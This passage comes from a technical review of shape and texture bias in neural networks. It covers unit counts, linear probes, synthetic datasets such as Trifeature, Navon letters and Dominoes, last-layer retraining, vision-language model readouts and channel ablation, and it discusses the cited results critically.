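| Network and task | Shape units removed: 100, then 300 | Texture units removed: 100, then 300 |
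|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, outline | 68.8, 61.6 | 69.3, 66.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet, outline | 64.6, 58.6 | 65.7, 55.0 |
| ImageNet, naming | 46.4, 38.0 | 44.7, 37.6 |
| Stylized ImageNet, naming | 37.1, 25.8 | 39.2, 27.9 |

On naming, the network trained on stylised images lost 11.3 points whether the researchers removed shape units or texture units, so it showed no special dependence on shape units. The outline results contradict the hypothesis. The shape-biased network lost more when the researchers removed texture units (10.7 points against 6.0), and the texture-biased network lost more when they removed shape units (7.2 against 3.0). This reversal may be noise, because the scores move irregularly and the paper gives no error margins. The experiment also measures what a trained readout depends on, not what the classifier's own head uses.

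### Does the count predict the answers?

Across training methods, the number of shape units and the shape bias mostly rise together. The 2022 paper tested this by adding a training term that rewards units for responding alike to two stylised versions of the same picture, which is close to training the network to raise the count itself.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape units | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
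| ImageNet | 17.0% | 21.8% |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 23.7% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary and stylised images, with the added term | 32.7% | 51.9% |
| Stylised images | 26.2% | 79.8% |
| Stylised images, with the added term | 36.0% | 83.1% |

The added term raised the shape count by nine or ten percentage points in both settings. It raised shape bias by 12.6 points in the network trained on both kinds of image, but by only 3.3 points in the one trained on stylised images alone. With the added term, the network trained on both kinds has more shape units than the stylised-only network has without it, but its shape bias is 28 points lower. Its head was also trained on ordinary photographs, in which texture is a good guide to the class.

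Among networks trained on the same images, the number of shape neurons only weakly predicts shape bias. The 2021 paper compares the two for ResNet-50, AlexNet and VGG-16, but two entries seem to be copying errors. ResNet-50's row repeats its own second-stage figures, and VGG-16's repeats ResNet-50's fourth-stage figures. If ResNet-50's share is taken from the correct stage and VGG-16's is calculated from its raw count, the three ImageNet-trained networks have almost identical proportions of shape neurons: 17.0% for ResNet-50, 17.3% for VGG-16 and 18.0% for AlexNet. Their shape biases are 22.1%, 17.2% and 42.9%, respectively.

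Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge*, extended earlier analyses to a much larger set of network architectures. They found that image classification accuracy correlated strongly with shape bias, whether they measured the bias at the output or in the layer before it. This suggests that the internal and behavioural measures agree across networks, although both could correlate strongly with accuracy and only weakly with each other. If each had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.28. More accurate networks may also simply be better at extracting many kinds of information.

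The numbers of shape and texture units were strongly anti-correlated, which Oliveira and colleagues regard as evidence that the two kinds of feature compete. If they counted units with the same softmax, the softmax itself produces some of the anti-correlation. Raising the texture score from 0 to 0.6 while the shape score stays at 0 lowers the shape count from 434 to 370 of 2,048 units. The correlations also trade off, because a unit whose value depends entirely on texture cannot also vary with shape.

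A correlation across networks also doesn't show how any one network uses its features. Training on stylised images changes the features and the head together, so the number of shape neurons and the number of shape answers can both rise even if the added neurons contribute little to the answers.

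## Controlled datasets in which the features are known

Nobody knows how often shape alone, or texture alone, would identify the class of an ImageNet photograph. If a network makes little use of shape, the reason might be that shape is less reliable in these photographs or that it is harder to extract. Synthetic data can separate the two explanations because the experimenter decides which features exist and how often each matches the label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used such data to track features in networks from initialization through training.

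### Letters and coloured shapes

The Navon images, named after the psychologist David Navon, show a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Each pair of different letters appears at five positions, which gives 26 × 25 × 5 = 3,250 images. The two letters are rotated independently by up to 45 degrees.

Each Trifeature image shows a single object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The object fits inside a 128-pixel square, which the researchers rotated and placed at random in a 224-pixel image. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to identify the texture. With 100 versions of each combination, the set has 100,000 images.

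The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to name one feature. They held out three values of each of the other features, so a network trained to name colours was tested on new shapes or textures. They then froze the network and trained linear probes for every feature on images in which the features were uncorrelated.

Trifeature's shapes appear at random positions and rotations, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the layout of a familiar photograph, as the cue-conflict probes could. But each shape has a single fixed outline, and a probe never has to generalise across different outlines of the same class, as it would with photographs of different cats.

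### What an untrained network passes on

Hermann and Lampinen also probed untrained networks, a baseline missing for the cue-conflict images. A probe recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet and from an untrained ResNet-50. Shape came second and texture third, both well above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven values. On the Navon letters, probes on the same AlexNet layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. For ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before pooling and slightly lower after it. A score far above chance therefore doesn't show, by itself, that the network learned anything about the feature in training.

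In the untrained AlexNet, accuracy fell through the fully connected layers for every feature. The layers themselves may therefore cause some of the loss of shape in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, but the rise in texture accuracy there must come from training. The comparison is inexact because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed fc6 and fc7 from 4,096 units to 29 for Trifeature and 95 for Navon, which probably made accuracy fall more steeply.

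### Training on one feature

Training made the relevant feature easier to decode, unless the probe already recovered it perfectly. The irrelevant features became harder to decode than before training, so training evidently weakened them, but decoding stayed above chance. For example, a probe can still partly recover colour from a network trained to name shapes, even though letting colour affect its answers could only lower the network's accuracy.

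### Two features that predict the label equally well

In photographs, shape, texture and colour are often correlated. To imitate this, the researchers made datasets in which two features each determined the label perfectly. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, while texture varied freely. They again trained the probes on uncorrelated images, so a probe for shape could not succeed by using colour.

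One of the two features always became much easier to decode than the other. When AlexNet could use either colour or shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training. Shape was much less decodable, and at pool3 and fc6 it was harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label without error. When AlexNet could use either shape or texture, shape became easier to decode than texture, and texture was harder to decode at pool3 than before training. ResNet-50 also favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. In every pair, the favoured feature had been easier to decode before training.

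An imperfect correlation with the label did surprisingly little to make a second feature more decodable. The researchers let one feature predict the label perfectly and varied how often the second matched the label, from 10% of images (no correlation) to 90%. In AlexNet, training mostly left the second feature no more decodable than before, almost regardless of the correlation, and made it slightly more decodable only at 90%.

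Shape is therefore easier to decode than texture in these images, whereas ImageNet-trained networks favour texture on the cue-conflict set. The contrast is clearest for ResNet-50, where probes on the ImageNet-trained network recovered texture better than shape. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture even after ImageNet training, and only the network's answers favoured texture. The Trifeature experiments measured decodability and did not test answers to images with conflicting features.

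If the same architecture can favour either feature, convolution alone doesn't explain texture bias. Hermann and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the Navon letters, which AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to classify by the large letter at least as accurately as by the small ones. They suggest that training on ImageNet favours texture because the dataset contains many dog breeds with similar outlines. The usual random cropping of training photographs adds to the bias because it often cuts off part of the object. Training on central crops instead raised shape bias from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16 and from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet.

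Shape is also unusually easy to pick out in Trifeature, because the images show ten clean outlines on a plain background, with texture only inside the object. Tartaglini and colleagues found that shape bias rose steadily in every network they tested as they faded out the background texture of the cue-conflict images.

### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen made the easier feature less reliable than the harder one. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the rest carried a hard one, the XOR of two inputs (whether they differ), which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy one's agreement between 50% and 100%. They trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples and measured how much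 it relied on each feature by making the other uninformative at test time.

The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor guide. But it already relied more on the easy feature when that feature was right only 80% of the time, even though the hard feature was right 90% of the time.

In this experiment, a linear probe on the last hidden layer recovered the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but reliably recovered the hard feature only when the tests showed that the network relied on it. Probes with their own hidden layer and four times as many training examples did little better. The network's last hidden layer still kept some information about the hard feature's inputs, since a probe could recover a single input about 80% of the time. That is not enough to reconstruct the feature reliably, because if a probe recovered both inputs of the XOR with 80% accuracy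 and independent errors, the combined answer would be right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

The small training set may also have favoured the easy feature. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that a complex feature is worth learning only once there is enough data for its better predictions to outweigh the added complexity of the rule. In their tests, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grew.

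Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, give a partial theory of the trade-off. They separate a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their model, μ is the distance of each class average from zero in standard deviations, so a feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28 and one that is right 80% of the time has μ = 0.84. Availability is a factor a that multiplies the feature's size in the input. For a wide two-layer network with ReLU units, they derive that the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

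a₁²μ₁² > a₂²μ₂²

By this formula, the network favors the 80% feature once it is more than 1.28 / 0.84 ≈ 1.5 times as large in the input as the 90% feature. A linear network has no such preference. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so the formula predicts the direction of the preference better than its size. The derivation also does not cover XOR, which is hard because of its form rather than because it is faint.

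The same researchers found a comparable effect in images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. Textures that fill most of a photograph may have a similar advantage over outlines.

### Digits on top of objects

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a probe could decode harder features that the network did not use in its decisions. They used "Dominoes", images with an easy picture (a handwritten 0 or 1) in the top half and a harder one below. The harder picture is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), or a car or truck from CIFAR-10. The bottom half always determines the label, and the top digit agrees with that label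 in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

The researchers trained a ResNet-20, a small residual network, and tested it on equal numbers of images from each of the four combinations of top and bottom. When the correlation in training was perfect, worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any combination) was 0% on all three versions, so for at least one mismatched combination every answer followed the digit on top.

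They then trained a linear probe on the network's last-layer features, using images in which the top digit no longer predicted the label. The probe reached 99% worst-group accuracy on the version with 7s and 9s. It also did well on the clothing version, but not on the version with cars and trucks.

As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted probes for the bottom half. The probes scored 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. For clothing and vehicles, these scores were about the same as those of the original probes with perfectly correlated training data. A network trained on 0s and 1s thus happens to develop features that can separate coats from dresses, so the high score for clothing isn't evidence that the network learned about clothing. Only the rise from 92.5% to 99% for the 7s and 9s suggests that the network learned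 something about the bottom half that did not decide its answers.

When the correlation was 95% or 99%, the probes beat the control on all three versions and did nearly as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone. But the probed networks had begun to use the harder feature, so they are weaker examples of a network carrying information it doesn't use.

The training method affects both how well a feature can be decoded and how much the classifier uses it. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) uses the vehicle version with a correlation of 95% to compare plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

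| Optimiser | Original images | Top digit blacked out | Probe for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |

With SGD, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the network's is 70 points, although the digit did not perfectly predict the label in training. Blacking out the digit barely improved the network's accuracy. This test can underestimate what a network has learned because, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, a black half resembles a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0. A network that uses the top half would then give nearly every image the same answer.

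A network can also come to rely much more on a feature while the feature's decodability barely changes. The experiments in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used images in which a digit and a vehicle each predicted the label perfectly. A small network trained normally relied entirely on the digit, and exchanging cars for trucks did not affect its answers. The researchers then retrained the network repeatedly, each time blocking the main weight directions of the earlier versions. In late rounds, exchanging the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images, but the accuracy of a linear probe for the vehicle was only slightly higher than in early rounds, at 69.3% (±3.9 points) compared with 65.1%.

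### When an unused feature stays decodable

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the harder feature is decodable if the correlation is below 100%, or if the two features differ less in difficulty than digits and vehicles do. The XOR experiment met the first condition, since the easy feature predicted the label correctly only 80% of the time, but the hard feature still could not be decoded. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that one can construct such examples, but argue that networks learn the harder feature well in many practical settings.

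Two differences probably explain the conflicting results. The harder feature in Dominoes was always right, so learning it helped the network classify some training images whenever the correlation was imperfect, whereas the hard feature in the XOR experiment was wrong 10% of the time. The more important difference is that features learned for another purpose can reveal a coat or a 7, as the control showed, but XOR can't be decoded linearly from the inputs. A network has to learn to compute XOR specifically, and training puts little pressure on it to do so if it relies on the easy feature.

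An intermediate case from another experiment in *The Rich and the Simple* supports this account. The hard feature was a function of eight binary inputs whose first term is a single input, so part of it is easy to extract. The easy feature matched the label 90% of the time. A network trained with SGD reached 89.6% accuracy, about what the easy feature alone would give. A probe for the hard feature still had a correlation of 0.51 with the feature's true value, which means it was right about 75% of the time.

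A probe's results could also depend on how long the network has been trained. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that, in similar experiments, a simpler or more strongly correlated shortcut slows the learning of the harder feature, but that units for the harder feature eventually emerge.

Shape in photographs resembles the Dominoes features more than XOR, because untrained networks already preserve some of it and it helps to identify at least some images. Probes should therefore be able to recover it from a texture-biased network. Some of what they recover may be a by-product of features the network learned for other purposes.

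### Features that a network computes equally well

Even when a network uses two features equally, they can take up very different shares of its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several independent features, each with its own output. In the simplest case, a small network received 32 binary inputs. Its easy output had to match one input, and its hard output had to indicate whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, including on new examples.

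To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature f, the researchers predicted the layer's activations from the feature's value and calculated

R²_f = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (total variance of the activations)

This analysis predicts the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. In a later discussion of the experiment in *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

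Although the hard feature was weaker, it was just as decisive for its own output. For each feature, the researchers calculated the average difference between the activations with it present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. They could flip every answer about either feature without changing any answer about the other, except when they changed the hard feature by an extremely large amount. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, which is possible because a readout can compensate for a small signal with a large weight.

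Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Hard features such as XOR can also be built from simpler steps in more than one way, and each way produces a different pattern in the activations. When the researchers both counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

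Networks sometimes represent a harder feature more strongly than an easier one. When trained to report the colour, shape and texture of a single object, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour first and shape last. With three objects in the image and different questions, both kinds represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Small networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

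These results weaken the case for judging a feature's importance from similarity measures or visualisations. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. The nearest-neighbour and cosine-similarity tests on ResNet-50 also depend heavily on the strongest signals, so their low scores for shape do not show how much weight the head gives to shape.

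*Representation biases* accepts that the differences in variance reflect real differences between the features and have real effects. The bias it describes is in the conclusions that researchers draw from variance. Lampinen and colleagues showed one effect of the differences in variance by training new classifiers on the finished representation, with a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied more on the easy feature, and increasingly so as the features became more reliable. A head trained on ordinary photographs, in which texture and shape usually agree, could favour texture for the same reason if texture is the stronger signal.

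A strong signal can also be unimportant. The untrained networks transmitted colour perfectly although they had no task to use it for. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a cue that could sway the answers of two language models of different sizes. A linear readout recovered the cue about equally well from both models (R² of 0.941 and 0.955), but the cue changed 29.7% of the smaller model's answers and 63.8% of the larger one's.

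*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) analyses more than 10,000 features of a network trained on ImageNet photographs. It finds that simpler features tend to appear earlier in training and to matter more to the network's decisions, though complex features still contribute.

Weighting every direction equally would not solve the problem either, because most directions in a layer that feeds only two binary outputs do not affect the answers.

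## Retraining the output layer on the same features

A linear probe for shape learns from labelled conflict images, whereas a network's own output layer learns to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers can reduce this difference by freezing the network and training a new output layer on its original task. If the new layer classifies more images by shape than the original did, the frozen features already contained shape information that an output layer trained on this task could use.

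### A new head trained on the same photographs

Hermann and colleagues trained new heads to compare networks that had learned with and without class labels. In one experiment, they froze the convolutional layers of an ordinary AlexNet, replaced its three fully connected layers with untrained ones and trained those on ImageNet. The new head was as accurate on ImageNet as the old one (57.0%), and the shape bias fell only slightly, from 30.6% to 29.9%. Two heads trained on ordinary photographs therefore reached about the same balance of shape and texture, so the preference for texture is unlikely to be an accident of how the first head developed.

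In the other experiment, they trained a single linear layer on pool3, again to predict the ImageNet classes. The table compares this layer with the three-layer head and the linear probe for shape.

| Readout on AlexNet's pool3 | Training images and labels | Matches shape | Matches texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New three-layer head | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 17.5% | 41.2% |
| New linear layer | ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 18.2% | 36.5% |
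| Linear probe for shape | Conflict images, 16 shape classes | 77.9% | not reported |

The last two readouts both compute weighted sums of pool3 activations, but their shape scores differ by 60 points. Most of that gap seems to come from the training images and labels.

The comparison isn't exact, because the two linear readouts used different copies of AlexNet. The copies were trained using different software, the probed one on central crops and the other on random crops. With three-layer heads trained on ImageNet, the two copies had shape matches of 19.3% and 17.5%, so the difference between them probably explains little of the 60-point gap.

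A more serious difference is that the probe had probably been trained on most of its test photographs in other textures, whereas the ImageNet-trained layer had been trained on none of the conflict images. If the probe's accuracy on new photographs was about 12%, near the low end of the possible range, training on conflict images would not have helped it recognize new objects by shape, and the whole gap between the two would come from photographs used in the probe's training.

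Probes decoded shape less accurately from fc6 and fc7 than from pool3, which suggested that those two layers remove shape information. But a linear classifier trained directly on pool3 features of ordinary photographs matched the shape only 0.7 points more often than the three-layer head did. The loss of shape information in fc6 and fc7 therefore cannot be the main reason AlexNet answers by texture.

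Shape bias still depends on the features. Hermann and colleagues also trained an AlexNet to detect whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, then froze its convolutional layers and trained the usual three-layer head on ImageNet. The resulting model's shape bias was 47.0%, compared with 29.8% with features learned from class labels. The increase came mainly because the head was worse at identifying textures. Texture match fell from 41.2% to 24.3%, while shape match rose only from 17.5% to 21.6%.

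### A new head trained on stylised images

If ordinary photographs teach a head to favour texture, the obvious next step is to train it on images in which texture is no help. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method Deep Feature Reweighting, and it is the standard form of last-layer retraining:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way, then discard its head.
2. Run a second set of images, in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the class, through the frozen network and store the features from its last layer.
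3. Train a new linear head to predict the class from the stored features.

The method works very well when the misleading cue is a background. The Waterbirds dataset shows land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A normally trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 74.9% of images in its worst combination of bird and background. A new head raised this to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% from a leading method that retrains the whole network with the combinations labelled. The original network had evidently already learned almost all the features needed to recognise the bird, but its head gave too much weight to the background.

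For texture, the researchers used Stylized ImageNet. They computed a standard ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled features for each of the dataset's 1.2 million images and trained a new head for all 1,000 classes, which took minutes on one graphics processor. They trained another head on ordinary and stylised images together. The table compares these heads with networks trained from scratch on the same images. All figures are percentages. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other depictions of objects, and ImageNet-C contains photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects.

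| ResNet-50 features trained on | Head trained on | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary | Stylised | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Ordinary | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| Stylised | Stylised | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Both | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |

Training a new output layer on stylised images raised the shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% but cut accuracy on ordinary photographs by 11 points. Training the whole network on the same images gave a shape bias of 81.4%, 60 points above the original. The new output layer's 12.6-point increase was only 21% of that.

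When trained on both kinds of image, the new head did much better by comparison, closing 69% of the gap between the standard network and one trained entirely on the mixture (9.2 of 13.3 points), with practically the same accuracy on ImageNet. The share of shape-based ability that seems to be already in the features therefore depends heavily on which fully trained network is used for comparison.

The results also differ between the other two test sets. On renditions, the head trained on both kinds of image gained 3.4 of the 3.8 points that full training gained, but on degraded photographs it gained only 0.9 of 5.9. A standard ResNet-50 seems to have most of the features needed for renditions, while degraded photographs require changes to earlier layers.

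Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the output layer of a ViT-B/16 on both kinds of image. The model's shape bias rose only slightly, from 36% to 39.9%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.7%.

### Why the new head falls short

These results suggest that some of the shape information is in the features and only needs a different head, while the rest is missing. Other evidence supports this. Training on stylised images changes the features, raising the share of shape units in the last stage of ResNet-50 from 17% to 26%. Pooling also removes information about position before the features reach either the old head or the new one.

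However, the 81.4% probably overstates how much shape information is missing. Training a network only on stylised images does little to develop features for real fur or skin, so the network may give few texture answers partly because it cannot recognise the textures. The standard ResNet-50 does have such features, and training a new head on stylised images may not teach the head to ignore them. If a painted surface barely activates a feature for elephant skin, training on stylised images does little to determine that feature's weight, but the feature becomes active again on a conflict image with real elephant skin.

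Separate counts of shape and texture matches would test this explanation, but the published comparison gives only their ratio. The new head's accuracy on held-out stylised images would be more informative. Comparing it with the top-five accuracy of the standard network (16.4%) and of one trained on stylised images (79.0%) would show how far a linear readout can recover the ability to classify without using texture.

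The choice of training images may also have limited the new head's accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of a network that predicted hair colour in celebrity photographs. The new head reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy when it learned from new photographs, but 80.7% when it learned from photographs the network had already trained on. They attribute the gap to systematic differences between a network's features for its training images and its features for new ones. Stylized ImageNet consists of repainted ImageNet photographs, so the ResNet-50 had trained on the originals. Repainting changes the images a great deal, and nobody knows whether the same problem arises with the repainted versions.

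### Shape training that disappears from the answers

Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds of image and then on ordinary ones alone. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's 21.4%, but it was more accurate on ImageNet (76.8%), renditions (25.6%) and degraded photographs (42.3%). It also did better than the standard network when researchers adapted it to find objects in images. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that its features capture shape well but its last layer gives more weight to texture.

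That is possible, but the final round of training on ordinary photographs also removed most of the gain in shape units. Readouts outlined objects no better from this network's features than from the standard network's. The network's advantages may therefore have little to do with shape.

Retraining the output layer could test whether this network's features contain more usable shape information than the standard network's. They would if a new output layer trained on stylised images gave this network a shape bias well above 34.0%. The published results do not include that test.

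### Language models as readouts

In a vision-language model, the readout is a language model instead of a linear layer. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with a written question. A user can change the readout's task by rewording the question, without retraining the model.

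Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed a range of these models the standard cue-conflict images and had them choose which of the 16 classes best described each image. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

Much of that shape bias is already in the encoder. Many of the models use an encoder from CLIP, which can classify images without a language model by comparing its features for the image with its features for each class name. The encoder has a shape bias of about 60% when used this way.

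In vision-language models, the language model changes the balance between cues, but not consistently towards shape. Of 11 models, five had a higher shape bias than their own encoder and six had a lower one. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and the largest were +7.4 and −9.5 points. The researchers conclude that vision-language models are more inclined towards shape than their encoders, but these direct comparisons do not support that as a general rule.

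The effect of the prompt is clearer, because the encoder receives only the image and its features stay the same when the question changes. Gavrikov and colleagues first wrote prompts that asked for the shape or the texture, then had another language model propose new prompts and revise them based on the results. For one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, while the share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture changed little. Since only the prompt differed, the features must have contained usable information about both cues on many of the images.

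The search used the same images as the final test, so the 23-point range may be somewhat too wide for new images. Prompting also fell far short of full control, since even with the best prompt for texture, the model's answers still matched the shape about half the time. Prompting for shape often gave results similar to those from neutral prompts, while prompting for texture had more effect.

The researchers also found that three models put almost all their probability on a single answer. In one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the shape class and the texture class were the two most probable options for only 17.7% of images. They interpreted this as the language model effectively disregarding the other cue. But a low probability under one question doesn't show that the information is gone, and the prompt experiments show that a different question can sometimes elicit it.

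### When the language model misses what the encoder contains

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) used six visual tasks to test whether a language model, which is a flexible readout, can find everything that a simple rule can find in an encoder's features. They connected each of four vision encoders to the language model Vicuna through a trained projector and left the encoder's weights unchanged, so they could compare the language model's answers with a direct readout of the same encoder.

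The direct readout required no training for five of the tasks. In three of these, one image has a marked point and a second image has four, and the task is to find which of the four matches the first image's point. The readout compares the encoder's features at the marked positions and picks the point with the most similar features. The table gives accuracy for the encoder DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In the last column, the language model received the question with a blank image.

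| Task | Guessing | Direct readout | Language model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of a similar object | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Same point in another view of a scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Part with the same function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Nearer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Picture in the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
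| Odd one out among three or four objects | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On most tasks, the language model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The direct readout was better on every task, and the other three encoders gave the same result.

The researchers then looked for where the information was lost. On the four tasks they traced through the layers, the direct readout still worked on features from the projector and from most layers of the language model, although accuracy sometimes fell sharply in the last layer. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt (up to ten, fitted on 1,000 examples) helped only a little. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the projector. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the language model's ability to use the features. However, the language model is also by far the largest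 of the three parts, so it may have had more capacity to learn the tasks.

The three matching tasks were easier for the direct readout because the researchers supplied the positions of the points and the rule for comparing them. The language model had to find the points in the picture, connect them with their letters and determine what to compare. Some of the gap must come from these extra steps.

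The art-style task helps test whether language models overlook shape in particular. Its direct readout compares Gram matrices, which style transfer uses to represent texture without spatial layout. This readout was correct on 67.5% to 76.1% of examples, depending on the encoder, while the language model scored between 42.7% and 53.8%. These models therefore also failed to use information about texture and style.

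A model's use of shape also seems to depend on whether the shape has a name. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), vision-language models match objects much better when the objects have familiar names, even though probes find enough information in the features to match objects with or without them. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. Training it directly on the matching task worked even better, so names aren't the only way to make the information usable. This is the clearest parallel to retraining a classifier's output layer, because further training let the model use shape information that a probe could already find.

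A language model can also do some of the visual processing itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of the attention mechanism in three models with CLIP encoders, so that each image feature contained less information about its surroundings. The language models could largely make up for the loss. A correct answer from a vision-language model is therefore weaker evidence about the encoder's features than one from a linear head, because the language model may have assembled the information itself.

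### Decodability and control by prompt

If a prompt works by selecting among cues that the features already contain, it should work best for cues that a probe can easily decode. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, using seven cue conflicts other than shape versus texture. In each image, different cues supported different objects. For example, one object was on the left and another on the right, or coarse detail came from one photograph and fine detail from another.

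They trained linear probes on every layer and, for each cue, searched for a prompt that made the model follow it. These probes were trained and tested on different source photographs, unlike the original shape probes, so they could not succeed by recognising a familiar picture. The third column gives, for four models, the share of answers that followed the requested cue, among those that matched any cue in the image.

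| Conflict | Best probe accuracy | Followed the requested cue |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, top or bottom | 96–99% | 99.8–100% |
| Object or written word | 96–99% | 96.5–99.6% |
| Foreground or background | up to 86% | 53.5–75.7% |
| Coarse or fine detail | up to 72% | 47.9–67.5% |
| Red, green or blue channel | up to 49% | 12.9–64.0% |

Prompts gave almost complete control over the cues that probes decoded almost perfectly, and much less control over the other cues. This pattern is only suggestive because there were so few kinds of conflict, but it fits the idea that a prompt cannot select a cue that the language model extracts poorly.

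Examples worked much worse than instructions. The researchers showed the models five conflict images with answers that all followed one cue, which is roughly a tiny version of a probe's training data. The models' answers mostly did not shift towards that cue. When the examples followed the written word, the models could describe that rule in 74% to 100% of cases but applied it to only 3% to 35% of new images.

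Finally, the researchers froze two of the models, trained 32 extra vectors for each cue, and fed these vectors into the vision encoder alongside the image. On classes absent from the training images, both models then followed the required cue, foreground or background, in at least 96.9% of answers that matched either one. The best prompts had reached at most 68.4% on the same models. For fine detail, the figure rose from 47.9% to 98.7% on one model and from 58.2% to 87.4% on the other. The vectors interact with the image features in every layer of the encoder, so they change the representation as well as how the language model uses it. The frozen weights can therefore still extract a cue that is hard to decode from the usual features.

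## Removing or changing features inside the network

To learn how a network's original readout uses its features, researchers change part of the network's representation of an image, without changing its weights, and compare its answers before and after. A probe can't answer this question because training one doesn't change the network's answers, and a new output layer can show only what a different readout would do with the features.

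Changing the picture is a less direct test than changing features inside the network. When Burgert and colleagues weakened texture with a filter, every layer of the network received a different input, and the filter may have altered other cues too. Gavrikov and colleagues trained vectors that acted inside the network, but these changed whatever helped the model follow the required cue. To test whether the network uses shape, a researcher has to find the part of a layer that carries shape and change only that part.

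### Switching off one channel at a time

A channel is one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. In *Intriguing generalization and simplicity of adversarially trained neural networks*, Agarwal, Chen and Nguyen (2020) set each channel in AlexNet's convolutional layers to zero, one at a time, and reclassified the cue-conflict images each time. A channel's Shape score is the number of images that the intact network assigned to the shape class but that get a different label when the channel is zeroed. Its Texture score is the same count for images originally assigned to the texture class.

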